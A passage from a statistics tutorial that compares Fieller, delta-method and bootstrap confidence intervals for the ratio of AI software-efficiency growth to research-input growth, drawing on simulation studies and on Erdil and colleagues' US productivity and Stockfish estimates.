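| Denominator slope | Approximate z-score | Mean, regression | Mean, corrected regression | Mean, ratio of slopes | Standard deviation, ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.16 |
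| 0.10 | 5 | 1.44 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 75 |

The regression estimate is far too low even at a z-score of 5, where the ratio of slopes still works well. An analyst who regresses log efficiency on a noisy measure of log input could therefore estimate $r$ to be below 1 when the true value is above 1. At lower z-scores, the ratio of slopes becomes extremely erratic, as expected from the heavy tails of a ratio. Vogelsang and Nawaz recommend using the ratio of slopes as the point estimate and reporting it with a Fieller interval, which always contains that estimate.

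To build the interval, they fit a trend to the combined series $z_t(r)$ and replace the usual residual variance with a long-run variance:

$$\hat\omega^2(r) = \hat v_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \kappa_j\, \hat v_j$$

Here $\hat v_0$ is the variance of the deviations from trend, $\hat v_j$ is the covariance between deviations $j$ dates apart, and the weights $\kappa_j$ reduce the influence of covariances between dates that are far apart. The standard error of the slope is then $\hat\omega(r)/\sqrt{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}$. Positive covariances make it larger. The limits still solve a quadratic, so the same three shapes occur.

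Estimating the covariances adds error. Vogelsang and Nawaz account for this error with critical values that depend on the bandwidth, which controls how many dates the covariances span. With their weights and a bandwidth of one tenth of the series, the critical value is 2.52 instead of 1.96.

With that bandwidth and 50 observations, their Fieller test wrongly rejected the true ratio in 6.5% of simulations, against a target of 5%. The rate was the same for every pair of slopes, including zero slopes, because the trends cancel at the true ratio and leave only noise. The conventional test based on the ratio of slopes was equally accurate for steep trends, but its error rate rose to 14% at a denominator slope of 0.02 and 23% at 0.002. The test based on the uncorrected regression already had an error rate of 61% at the steeper slope of 0.10.

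The drawback is that Fieller sets are sometimes unbounded. At a denominator slope of 0.05, 72% of the sets were intervals and 28% were two half-lines. When both slopes were zero, 81% were the whole real line.

Long series can also produce unbounded confidence sets, as the temperature data show. For 1979 to 2014, one pair of global series gave a ratio of 0.90 with an interval of 0.68 to 1.07. Vogelsang and Nawaz then allowed both trends to change at the end of 1998. For 1999 to 2014, the same pair gave a ratio of 1.45, but surface warming was no longer statistically significant, and the confidence set was the whole real line despite 16 years of monthly data. An analyst who suspects that reasoning models changed the pace of AI progress could allow for a break in the same way, but would also lose precision in each period.

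An unbounded set can still rule out specific values. With another satellite record, the set for land temperatures after 1998 contained every value below 0.63 or above 40. This excludes 1.1, the ratio that earlier researchers had tested as the climate models' value over land. Similarly, the set in case C has no upper limit but excludes positive values of $r$ below 0.32.

*Testing Hypotheses About Ratios of Linear Trend Slopes in Systems of Equations* (Vogelsang, 2026) extends the approach to comparisons between several ratios, but its test is not fully robust when the slopes are very small.

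Two features of AI data limit the use of these methods. First, a handful of annual figures is too few to estimate serial correlation; the shortest series in Vogelsang and Nawaz's simulations had 50 observations. Second, the method assumes that each series returns to a fixed trend line. That is plausible for temperature, and Vogelsang and Nawaz found strong statistical support for it in their data. It is less plausible for software efficiency, because a better algorithm raises efficiency permanently and later progress builds on the higher level.

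If shocks are permanent, it is better to work with yearly changes in log efficiency and log input. Their averages are the growth rates, and for each candidate $r$ the analyst tests whether the yearly values of $\Delta \ln A_t - r\,\Delta \ln I_t$ have mean zero. With $m$ yearly changes that are normal and independent from year to year, the test has $m-1$ degrees of freedom and the Fieller set is exact. With three yearly changes, the critical value is 4.30, so $r$ has an upper limit only if input growth is more than 4.3 standard errors above zero.

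## Bootstrap intervals for the ratio

To bootstrap a confidence interval, the analyst simulates many datasets that resemble the real one, computes the ratio in each, and bases the interval on how much the ratios vary. This seems to avoid the delta method's linear approximation and Fieller's assumption of normal errors, but the interval depends heavily on how the analyst summarises the simulated ratios, and the usual summaries fail when input growth is poorly measured.

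### Generating the draws

An analyst who has only two published growth rates and their standard errors can draw from a normal distribution, which makes the bootstrap parametric. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, each draw is

$$g_A^* = \hat g_A + s_A X, \qquad g_I^* = \hat g_I + s_I\left(\rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Y\right), \qquad r^* = \frac{g_A^*}{g_I^*}$$

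An analyst who has the underlying data can instead resample them with replacement, without assuming normality. Siani, de Peretti and Moatti (2018), in *Revisiting methods for calculating confidence region for ICERs*, describe both versions for cost-effectiveness ratios, which divide the extra cost of a treatment by its extra health benefit. They resample each patient's cost and benefit as a pair to preserve the correlation between them. For $r$, the analyst would resample whole years, keeping each year's change in log efficiency paired with that year's change in log input. This assumes that the changes are independent from year to year.

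Resampling works badly with very few years. Three years of data give only 27 equally likely resamples, and one of them repeats the year with the highest ratio three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. If input grew every year, the interval therefore always runs from the lowest yearly ratio to the highest. Bang and Zhao (2026), in *Meta‐Analysis of Cost‐Effectiveness*, resample whole studies and expect their method to perform poorly with fewer than about five studies, because so many resamples are identical.

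### Four ways to summarise the draws

The simplest summary is the standard deviation of the draws, which serves as a standard error. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This assumes that the estimate is normally distributed around the true value, with a spread that doesn't depend on that value.

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the draws. It makes the weaker assumption that some increasing transformation of the ratio makes the estimate normal and unbiased with a constant spread. The analyst doesn't have to know the transformation.

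Bias-corrected intervals also use percentiles of the draws, but not necessarily those two. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, explain the version known as BCa, which replaces the percentile $\alpha$ with

$$\Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z_\alpha}{1 - a(z_0 + z_\alpha)}\right)$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the normal critical value for $\alpha$. The constant $z_0$ corrects for bias, and the analyst can estimate it from the share of draws below the original estimate. The constant $a$ measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. BCa still requires a transformation to normality, but it allows some bias and a changing spread.

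The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, divides the error in each draw by a standard error recalculated for that draw:

$$t^* = \frac{r^* - \hat r}{s_r^*}$$

Percentiles of $t^*$ then replace ±1.96 in the delta-method interval. The method assumes that the distribution of $t^*$ doesn't depend on the true growth rates.

For the running example, with normal draws and uncorrelated errors, the four methods give:

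| Summary | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.30 to 1.61 | no stable value |
| Percentile | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.31 to 4.57 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.33 to 4.9 |
| Studentised | 0.48 to 1.65 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| Fieller, for comparison | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.36 to 6.63 |

The standard error has no stable value in case B because the ratio has no finite variance. Correcting the point estimate by subtracting the bias found in the draws has the same problem, because their mean doesn't exist either. *When Pulling Yourself Up by Your Bootstraps* (Hoch, 2007) illustrates how this correction can leave a cost-effectiveness ratio more biased than before.

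The studentised interval does worst in case B, although it is among the most accurate in many other problems. When simulated input growth is close to zero, $r^*$ is very large but its standard error is larger still, so $t^*$ is small. The most extreme ratios therefore don't produce extreme values of $t^*$, and the interval is too short. DiCiccio and Efron warn of the opposite fault, very long intervals caused by numerical instability. Siani and colleagues also consider the method unstable for ratios, because it needs an estimate of the ratio's variance.

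DiCiccio and Efron consider about 2,000 bootstrap draws suitable for confidence limits and about 200 enough for a standard error. In case A, the upper percentile limit has a simulation error of about 0.03 with 2,000 draws. In case B, where few draws fall near the limit, the error is 0.40, and reducing it to 0.06 takes about 100,000 draws.

### Why percentile limits match Fieller's

The bootstrap and Fieller intervals agree in case A because their endpoints solve the same quadratic. If simulated input growth is positive, $r^*$ is below some value $t$ exactly when $g_A^* - t g_I^*$ is negative. That difference is normal, so the share of draws below $t$ is $\Phi(-T(t))$, where $T$ is Fieller's test statistic. The 2.5th percentile is the value of $t$ at which $T$ is 1.96, and the 97.5th is the value at which $T$ is −1.96. These are the two roots of Fieller's quadratic, so a parametric bootstrap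 of two published growth rates is a slow way to solve it and adds no information.

The bootstrap and Fieller's formula can give similar intervals, as an example from clinical data shows. Yao, Kaur and colleagues, in *Alternative Method to Bootstrap to Obtain Confidence Interval for Relative Treatment Difference*, calculated the difference between a drug's effect and a placebo's as a percentage of the placebo's effect. For one outcome, a bootstrap with 10,000 runs gave an interval of −46.0% to −29.7% and took more than an hour. Fieller's formula gave −46.7% to −29.3% immediately.

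The match fails when some draws have negative input growth. These draws are evidence that input growth may be close to zero, and so that $r$ may be very large. But their ratios are negative, so sorting puts them at the bottom. If $p$ is their share, and negative efficiency growth is rare enough to ignore, the share of draws below any positive $t$ becomes $\Phi(-T(t)) + p$.

In case B, $p$ is 1.1%, so negative draws make up almost half of the 2.5% below the lower limit, and the limit falls from 0.36 to 0.31. The percentile interval cuts off 3.6% of the distribution at the upper end instead of 2.5%, so the upper limit falls from 6.63 to 4.57. The bias correction helps only slightly. Because 51.1% of the draws are below the estimate, it raises the limits to 0.33 and 4.9. No increasing transformation can make these draws normal, because the ratio jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity as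 input growth passes through zero.

If $p$ exceeds 2.5%, the lower limit becomes negative. This happens when the denominator z-score is below 1.96, which is also when the Fieller set becomes unbounded. In case C, the percentile interval is −4.9 to 7.8, while the Fieller set consists of all values below −4.84 or above 0.32. The percentile interval therefore includes every value that Fieller's test rejects and leaves out the values above 7.8, which the test accepts. The interval is also finite, and Koschat proved that no method that always gives finite intervals can keep its confidence level.

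### Sorting by angle, or inverting the ratio

One remedy is to plot each draw as a point, with input growth on the horizontal axis and efficiency growth on the vertical axis, and sort the points by their angle around the origin instead of by their ratio. Points just to the left of the vertical axis, where the ratio is a large negative number, then come right after those with the largest positive ratios. Bang and Zhao give an example in which −1000 comes next to 9999 for this reason. Leaving out 2.5% of the points at each end of this order gives the Fieller sets, which are 0.36 to 6.63 in case B and the values below −4.84 and above 0.32 in case C.

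The bootstrap is unable to produce two half-lines only when the ratios are sorted numerically, as is usual, though Siani and colleagues list this as a general disadvantage of the method. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* applies an angle-based bootstrap to a trial of heart devices. For one group of patients, the confidence set was every cost-effectiveness ratio below −$692 or above $34,706.

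Sorting by angle works less well when the draws surround the origin, because a circle of points has no natural beginning or end. In that case, Bang and Zhao count 47.5% of the draws in each direction from the middle, but note that the resulting interval is unlikely to be informative. *Problems with interval estimates of the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* (1999) similarly calls reordering a partial solution.

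An even simpler remedy for the running example is to bootstrap $1/r$, because its denominator, efficiency growth, is negative in only about one draw in 8,000. In case B, the ordinary percentile interval for $1/r$ is 0.15 to 2.78, and inverting the limits gives 0.36 to 6.63 for $r$. In case C, the interval for $1/r$ is −0.21 to 3.13, the same as the Fieller set. Bootstrapping $1/r$ works whenever the numerator of $r$ is far from zero, even if the denominator is not.

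### The US productivity fit

Heavy-tailed draws caused trouble in a real estimate of $r$. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to US productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014, estimating the exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately and dividing them. They then refitted the model to 100 bootstrap datasets:

| | Estimate | Bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
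| $\beta$ | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| $r = \lambda/\beta$ | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| $r$, runs with $\lambda > 0$ only | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The standard error of 17.4 is about seventy times the estimate. Erdil and colleagues explain that the bootstrap distribution of $r$ is roughly a ratio of two correlated normal variables, so its standard error should be infinite, and they print an infinity sign beside the number. With 100 runs, a single ratio of about 174 or −174 would be enough to produce a standard error this large.

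Six of the 100 runs had a negative $\lambda$, which would mean that more research slows progress. Erdil and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Without those six runs, the median is 0.251 and the standard error is 0.056.

Removing runs with a negative numerator, $\lambda$, also removes most of the runs in which the denominator, $\beta$, is near zero, because the errors in $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positively correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the delta method would give a standard error of about 0.19, whereas a standard error of 0.056 requires a correlation of about 0.95. At that correlation, normal draws with $\beta$ close to zero have an average $\lambda$ of about −0.35. A much larger bootstrap would still have a few runs with $\beta$ near zero after the removal, so even the standard error of 0.056 depends on extreme draws being too rare to appear in 100 runs.

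Discarding the six runs assumes that $\lambda$ is positive, and these data don't establish that. A likelihood-ratio test of $\lambda = 0$ gives a $p$-value of 0.13, and the share of negative runs suggests one of about 0.06. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research input affects productivity at all.

A positive $\lambda$ is still a reasonable assumption on other grounds, but the assumption restricts the true value of $\lambda$, while discarding runs restricts the estimates. If an analyst required every fit to have $\lambda \ge 0$ instead of discarding the six runs, most of them would probably end up at $\lambda = 0$, where $r$ is zero. Since the six runs make up 6% of the total, the lower limit of a 95% percentile interval would then be zero.

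A rough calculation with Fieller's method supports this. With the bootstrap standard errors and a correlation of 0.95, the Fieller set is −0.46 to 0.34, or 0 to 0.34 if negative values are excluded. The standard error of 0.056 implies an interval of 0.14 to 0.36, which has almost the same upper limit but a lower limit that the data don't support. The upper limit matters most for whether $r$ exceeds 1, and it is far below 1 in both intervals.

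In the running example, discarding draws distorts the interval more. Removing every draw with negative input growth gives a percentile interval of 0.36 to 4.60 in case B and 0.31 to 8.1 in case C. The lower limits are now about right, but the upper limits are far too low, because the discarded draws were evidence for large values of $r$. An analyst who knows that $r$ is positive should keep all the draws, construct the Fieller set, and only then remove the negative values.

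### Why Stockfish had no such problem

Erdil and colleagues used the same procedure for Stockfish, again with 100 bootstrap runs. This time the standard error of $r$ was only 0.15, and they did not need to discard any runs.

The difference arises because the data determine $\beta$ more precisely for Stockfish than for US productivity. For US productivity, the estimate of $\beta$ is 2.2 standard errors from zero, slightly fewer than the denominator in case B. For Stockfish, it is 0.476 with a standard error of 0.066, or 7.2 standard errors from zero, which is more than in case A. A negative $\beta$ would practically never occur in the Stockfish bootstrap, while normal draws for US productivity would produce one in about 65 runs.

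Stockfish's larger sample, about 255 measurements of efficiency against 66 usable observations for productivity, is only part of the explanation. US productivity and research input rose together steadily, and the correlation between their logs is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues show that a correlation of $\rho$ between the two series multiplies the effective sample size for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$ by $1 - \rho^2$. The 67 years of productivity data are therefore equivalent to only about three independent observations. In the Stockfish data, testing effort rose and fell while efficiency kept improving, so the two series are much less correlated.

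The choice of method hardly matters when the denominator is this precise. The symmetric interval for Stockfish is 0.53 to 1.12. Fieller's method gives about 0.54 to 1.15 if the correlation between the errors in $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is 0.48, the value that the reported standard errors imply.

### Bootstrapping the test statistic

A better general solution is to bootstrap Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio. The statistic never divides by input growth, so a simulated denominator near zero causes no trouble. An analyst with yearly data can proceed as follows:

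1. Choose a candidate $r$ and calculate $d_t = \Delta \ln A_t - r\,\Delta \ln I_t$ for each year, as in Fieller's test on yearly changes.
2. Divide the average of $d_t$ by its standard error to get $T(r)$.
3. Resample the years many times. In each resample, subtract the original average from the new one and divide by the new standard error to get $T^*$.
4. Find $q$, the 95th percentile of the absolute values of $T^*$.
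5. Keep the candidate if $|T(r)|$ is no greater than $q$, and repeat for other candidates.

von Luxburg and Franz prove that a set built in this way, from a separate interval for each candidate, has the same coverage as those intervals. Like a Fieller set, it can be unbounded. With three years of data, for instance, one resample in nine repeats a single year. Its standard error is zero and $T^*$ is infinite, so $q$ is infinite too and the method keeps every value of $r$. The percentile method would have reported a finite interval from the same three years.

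Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, proposed a quicker version. The analyst calculates $q$ only once, at the estimate $\hat r$, and uses it in place of 1.96 in Fieller's quadratic. With normal draws and known standard errors, $q$ is 1.96 and the result is the ordinary Fieller set, so the method helps only an analyst who has the underlying data. With those data, $q$ adapts to errors that aren't normal, and Hwang shows that the coverage error then shrinks faster with sample size than with Fieller's own method.

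The method is less general than it appears. Using one $q$ for every candidate requires $T$ to have the same distribution in each case. As von Luxburg and Franz point out, this amounts to assuming that the errors in the two growth rates have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal.

They also advise against using separate upper and lower percentiles of $T^*$, even if its distribution is skewed. The limits then come from two different quadratics, and the set can be unbounded in one direction only. Such a set implies that the sign of input growth is known, even if the interval for input growth includes zero. In their simulations, this happened in about 20 of 1,000 samples.

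The same simulations suggest that bootstrapping the statistic seldom improves on Fieller's formula. With normal or exponential data, Fieller's sets covered the true ratio slightly more often than intended, and Hwang's slightly less often, even with 20 observations. Averages of 20 observations were close enough to normal for Fieller's method to work, so von Luxburg and Franz recommend it for data with a finite variance.

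Coverage fell below 20% for both methods, against a target of 90%, when neither variable had a finite variance and their heavy tails pointed in opposite directions. For such data, von Luxburg and Franz bootstrap a separate interval for each average and divide one interval by the other, as in the rectangle method. When those separate intervals were designed for heavy tails, coverage never fell below 70%.

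## Choosing between the intervals: coverage and width

The methods give these 95% intervals for the running example:

| Method | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.35 to 1.56 | −0.01 to 1.92 | −0.29 to 2.21 |
| Log-scale delta | 0.51 to 1.80 | 0.35 to 2.62 | 0.26 to 3.54 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.31 to 4.57 | −4.9 to 7.8 |
| Fieller | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.36 to 6.63 | below −4.84, or above 0.32 |

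In case A, the choice of method moves each limit by less than 0.25. In case B, the upper limit ranges from 1.92 to 6.63, although every method uses the same four numbers. The methods differ in how they treat the chance that input growth is much lower than measured, which would make $r$ much higher than 0.96. A narrower interval is better only if it still contains the true value as often as its confidence level states.

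### How often each interval misses, and on which side

Suppose the true growth rates are 1.10 and 1.15, so that the true $r$ is 0.96, and many teams measure both rates with the standard errors of each case. Integrating over the two normal distributions gives the percentage of teams whose whole interval lies below the true $r$, and the percentage whose whole interval lies above it:

| Method | A: below | A: above | B: below | B: above | C: below | C: above |
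|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 4.1 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Log-scale delta | 0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Fieller | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

(For Fieller sets with a gap in the middle, the figures count rejections of the true $r$ in each direction. The log-scale method also gives no interval at all to 1.1% of teams in case B and 5.0% in case C, because their estimated input growth is negative.)

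The delta method's total coverage is 95.7% in case A, 91.3% in case B and 88.4% in case C. That is better than its crude approximation might suggest, but nearly all the misses occur because the upper limit is too low. In case A, this happens in 4.1% of samples instead of the nominal 2.5%, while the lower limit is almost never too high. An analyst who uses the interval to rule out large values of $r$ will therefore be wrong more often than the nominal rate, although the interval is conservative for ruling out small values.

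In case A, the log-scale interval errs in the opposite direction. Most of the noise comes from efficiency growth, and a team that overestimates efficiency growth gets a ratio that is too high and a relative standard error that is too small.

These figures overstate how well the approximate methods perform, because they assume that the true values equal the estimates. The data in case B are also consistent with true input growth of 0.40, which is 1.5 standard errors below the estimate. With efficiency growth of 1.10, the true $r$ would then be 2.75, and the delta-method interval would contain it in only 78% of samples. The log-scale interval would miss it in 8% of samples and would not exist in another 21%. The percentile bootstrap interval would contain it in about 97%, and Fieller's set in 95%.

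The percentile bootstrap has good coverage over most of the plausible range. Its coverage is poor only when input growth is a small fraction of its standard error, and falls to about two thirds when input growth is a tenth of its standard error. Even where coverage is good, as in case C, the interval can include values that Fieller's test rejects.

The worst option is to ignore the error in input growth. An analyst does this by treating growth in research spending or staff as a known number and attaching a range only to software progress. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and found published studies that used it. For the running example, it gives 0.45 to 1.47 in all three cases. Intervals computed this way contain the true $r$ in 90% of samples in case A, 70% in case B and 58% in case C.

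### What the simulation studies found

Most published comparisons come from psychology, medicine and economics, but they concern the same kind of ratio, with a roughly normal estimate in both the numerator and the denominator. Franz simulated samples of 20 and 500 paired measurements over a grid of coefficients of variation. Fieller's coverage was always close to 95%. The delta method and the standard bootstrap were accurate when the denominator was usually significantly different from zero, and failed when it was not. Franz accepts them if the denominator's coefficient of variation is below 1/3 (a z-score above 3). Case A meets this condition, but cases B and C don't.

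Franz also tested dividing each pair of measurements and averaging the ratios, much as an analyst might average yearly values of $r$. The intervals from this method became less accurate with more data, because they narrowed around a biased value. With 20 pairs, they were accurate if the coefficient of variation of the individual denominators was below 1, but with 500 pairs it had to be below 0.03.

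Hirschberg and Lye likewise conclude that the delta and Fieller intervals coincide when the denominator is more than about three standard errors from zero, and that Fieller's has better coverage otherwise. "Coincide" is generous at a z-score of 3. The following intervals keep the growth rates and $s_A$ of the running example and change only $s_I$:

| Denominator z-score | Delta | Fieller |
|---|---|---|
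| 3 | 0.15 to 1.76 | 0.39 to 2.95 |
| 5 | 0.32 to 1.59 | 0.42 to 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.41 to 1.50 | 0.44 to 1.55 |

A z-score of 3 is enough for tolerable total coverage, but the upper limits agree closely only at about 10.

Wang, Wang and Carroll (2015), in *The Direct Integral Method for Confidence Intervals*, give the most detailed figures on width. They simulated the ratio of two regression slopes, each estimated from a separate group, with a true ratio of 1 and 2,000 repetitions per setting. Their Wald interval is symmetric around the estimate, like the delta-method interval. Some of their results for 95% intervals are:

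| Denominator z-score | Observations per group | Coverage, Wald | Coverage, Fieller | Median width, Wald | Median width, Fieller | Unbounded Fieller sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 18 | 88.6% | 96.1% | 1.74 | 2.97 | 18.2% |
| 3.6 | 25 | 91.4% | 96.5% | 1.51 | 2.11 | 7.1% |
| 4.8 | 25 | 92.2% | 95.9% | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.0% |
| 5.3 | 50 | 93.0% | 95.8% | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.2% |

When the denominator's z-score is about 5, Fieller's extra coverage adds little width, with the median set 13% to 22% wider. At a z-score of 2.9, the median set is 71% wider and nearly one set in five is unbounded. Case B's denominator is less precise than the one in even this weakest setting.

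The parametric bootstrap also had good coverage in these simulations, between 94% and 96% in the same four settings. However, its widths at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels are proportional to the normal critical values, which implies that the intervals used the standard deviation of the draws. That standard deviation is unstable for a ratio. In the weakest setting, the median width was 4.23 but the average was 1,948. The bootstrap achieved its coverage there with intervals that were often far too wide, so the result is little evidence of how well percentile intervals perform.

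Leitner (2023), in *Imprecision in the Estimation of Willingness to Pay Using Subjective Well-Being Data*, did test percentile intervals. Each of 100,000 simulated surveys had 1,000 respondents, and the ratio measured how much money people would give up for some other good. The numerator and denominator had the same expected z-score:

| Expected z-score | Coverage, delta | Coverage, percentile bootstrap |
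|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 95.1% |

With a z-score near 3, the symmetric interval covered the true ratio 93.3% of the time in Leitner's simulations but only 88.6% in those of Wang and colleagues. Coverage was probably lower in the second set because it used only 18 observations per group. With so few observations, the standard errors are themselves poorly estimated, which adds to the error from the straight-line approximation. Growth rates fitted to a few years of AI data have the same problem. The coverage figures for the running example are therefore optimistic for such growth rates, because they treat the standard errors as known.

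The delta method's accuracy also depends on the confidence level. At an expected z-score of 3, Leitner's nominal 99% intervals covered the ratio 97.1% of the time, and the nominal 80% intervals 84.9%. A normal curve has less probability in its tails than the true distribution, so the intervals are too short at high confidence levels and too long at low ones. An 80% delta-method range for $r$ may therefore be fairly safe even when a 99% range isn't.

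Two older studies compared methods of computing confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios. In *Confidence Intervals for Cost–Effectiveness Ratios* (1997), Polsky, Glick and colleagues simulated clinical trials with normal and log-normal costs, two pairs of death rates, and correlations between costs and effects from −0.5 to 0.5. The bootstrap and Fieller's method had more accurate coverage than the delta method, which tended to set the upper limit too low, the same one-sided error as in the running example.

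*Constructing confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios* (1999) varied the sample size, both coefficients of variation and the covariance. Every method that assumed a normal distribution for the ratio did poorly, including bootstrap versions. So did combining the separate intervals for costs and effects. Bootstrapping therefore doesn't avoid the problems of assuming normality if the analyst reports the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the draws.

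Ratsimalahelo's results are less favourable to Fieller's method. In simulations with log-normal data, coverage fell well short of 95% for both methods. With 25 observations and a correlation of 0.8, it was 81.2% for Fieller's method and 80.8% for the delta method. With 1,000 observations, it was still only 86.3% and 85.7%. Averages of 1,000 such observations are very close to normal, so skewness can't easily explain the shortfall, and the result is weak evidence against either method. Both methods were accurate with normal data, but the denominators in that design were at least 25 standard errors from zero.

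### The strongest case for the delta method

For decades, economists have used delta-method intervals for instrumental-variables estimates, which in the simplest case are ratios of two regression coefficients. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, argue that these intervals are usually reliable, even when the denominator is weak.

Their setting is mathematically the same as the one here: two jointly normal estimates with known standard errors. Coverage then depends on just two quantities. One is the true denominator's distance from zero in standard errors. The other is the correlation between the error in $\hat g_A - r\hat g_I$ and the error in $\hat g_I$, written $\eta$ here:

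$$\eta = \frac{s_{AI} - r s_I^2}{s_I\sqrt{s_A^2 - 2 r s_{AI} + r^2 s_I^2}}$$

Angrist and Kolesár calculated the coverage for every combination. However weak the denominator is, a nominal 95% interval has at least 95% coverage if $\eta$ is between −0.565 and 0.565, and at least 90% if $\eta$ is between −0.76 and 0.76. A weaker denominator increases both the bias and the standard error, and unless $\eta$ is extreme, the wider interval makes up for the bias. These results are consistent with the theorems on bounded intervals, which concern the worst case over all values of the ratio, including values that push $\eta$ towards 1 or −1.

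When the errors in the two growth rates are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to

$$\eta = -\frac{cv_I}{\sqrt{cv_A^2 + cv_I^2}}$$

where $cv_A$ and $cv_I$ are the relative standard errors of efficiency growth and input growth. The correlation $\eta$ is −0.54 in case A, −0.85 in case B and −0.91 in case C. Case A is just inside the stricter limit, which fits its total coverage of 95.7%. Cases B and C are outside both limits, so the result offers them no reassurance.

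In terms of relative standard errors, the limits mean that with uncorrelated errors the delta method has full coverage if $cv_I$ is less than about 0.68 times $cv_A$, and at least 90% coverage if it is less than about 1.17 times $cv_A$. So the delta method is safest when software progress is the more poorly measured of the two growth rates. Leitner's simulations support this, since $\eta$ was about −0.74 at every z-score and coverage never fell below 92%.

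Correlation between the two growth-rate errors can change the choice of interval. In case A, a correlation of −0.5 would move $\eta$ to −0.80, beyond the looser limit, while a correlation of 0.5 would move it to −0.16. In case B, even a correlation of 0.5 leaves $\eta$ at −0.78. Ratsimalahelo attributes a similar rule to Hirschberg and Lye: the delta and Fieller intervals can be close despite a noisy denominator if the correlation has the same sign as the ratio, and the delta method does worst if the signs differ. For a positive $r$, the delta method therefore does worst when the correlation is negative, and shared data on training compute can produce a negative correlation.

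Angrist and Kolesár argue that extreme values of $\eta$ are rare in practice. In three well-known studies, of schooling, family size and class size, the estimates of $\eta$ never exceeded 0.47 in absolute value. They attribute this to most causal effects in such research being modest compared with the overall variation in the outcome. This argument doesn't carry over to $r$. With uncorrelated errors, $\eta$ exceeds 0.71 in absolute value whenever input growth has the larger relative standard error, and nothing about AI research rules that out.

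Michael Keane and Timothy Neal object that conventional tests make nearly all their false rejections on one side, even with strong denominators. Angrist and Kolesár reply that the usual standard is total coverage. That standard is reasonable for an interval that only summarises precision, but it is less suitable for $r$, because readers mostly want to know whether the value is above or below 1, and a delta-method interval that misses is nearly always too low.

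Their most persuasive point is that Fieller intervals are longer than delta-method intervals, by their calculation about 15% to 32% longer when the denominator's z-score is 4 and about 9% to 18% longer when it is 5. If $\eta$ is small, the extra length adds almost no coverage. In case A, though, the Fieller interval is only 8% longer. In case B, it is more than three times as long, but there the delta method's coverage is below 95%.

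### Why the z-score shouldn't decide which estimates appear

The z-score is calculated from the estimated denominator, so it is noisy too. A weak denominator can have a high z-score by chance, and this happens in samples where input growth is overestimated and $r$ is underestimated.

In Leitner's simulations, keeping only surveys with an estimated z-score of at least 3 reduced coverage when the expected z-score was 2. About 16% of the surveys met this cutoff, and among them the delta method's coverage was 67.7% and even Fieller's was only 86.4%. When the expected z-score was 5, the cutoff removed less than 3% of the surveys and made little difference. Angrist and Kolesár also warn against such cutoffs, except for discarding estimates whose denominator has the wrong sign, which barely affects coverage and roughly halves the median bias.

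An analyst who switches from Fieller to the delta method whenever the z-score looks high has a milder version of this problem. The analyst can avoid it by calculating the Fieller set every time and publishing it whatever its shape. The z-score then affects only how the analyst describes the result.

### A decision rule

| Denominator z-score | Running example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | none | The Fieller interval. The delta and percentile intervals will be almost the same. |
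| 3 to 10 | A (5.75) | The Fieller interval. A percentile bootstrap is a good substitute, but the delta method's upper limit is too low. |
| 1.96 to 3 | B (2.30) | The Fieller interval at 95% and at a lower level such as 80%. |
| Below 1.96 | C (1.64) | The Fieller set. If $r$ must be positive, this usually means a lower limit and no upper limit. |

In case B, the 80% Fieller interval is 0.52 to 2.26, compared with 0.36 to 6.63 at 95%. Reporting both shows that the very high values of $r$ depend on input growth being near the bottom of its range. In case C, the analyst can claim only that $r$ is above 0.32, unless they can justify a lower bound for input growth.

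For growth rates fitted to short series, the larger $t$ critical value replaces 1.96 in this rule.

If a published estimate comes with only a delta-method interval, readers can recalculate the Fieller set from the two growth rates, their standard errors and their covariance. Studies often omit the covariance, and Leitner recommends publishing it for this reason. A report of $r$ should state:

- both growth rates in natural logs per year, with their standard errors, sources and time periods
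- the covariance of the two errors or, if it is unknown, the interval under a plausible positive and a plausible negative correlation
- the denominator z-score
- the method, confidence level and critical value, and the full confidence set before any negative values are removed
- for a bootstrap, the number of draws, how they became an interval, and what happened to draws with negative input growth
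- how research input was measured, and what $r$ would be under at least one other reasonable measure

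## Testing whether r exceeds one without dividing

When input growth is positive, $r > 1$ is equivalent to $g_A > g_I$. An analyst who only wants to know whether $r$ is above or below one can therefore subtract the growth rates instead of dividing them.

### The difference test

The estimated difference is $D = \hat g_A - \hat g_I$. If the errors are normal, $D$ is normal too. Its mean is the true difference and its variance is

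$$s_D^2 = s_A^2 + s_I^2 - 2 s_{AI}$$

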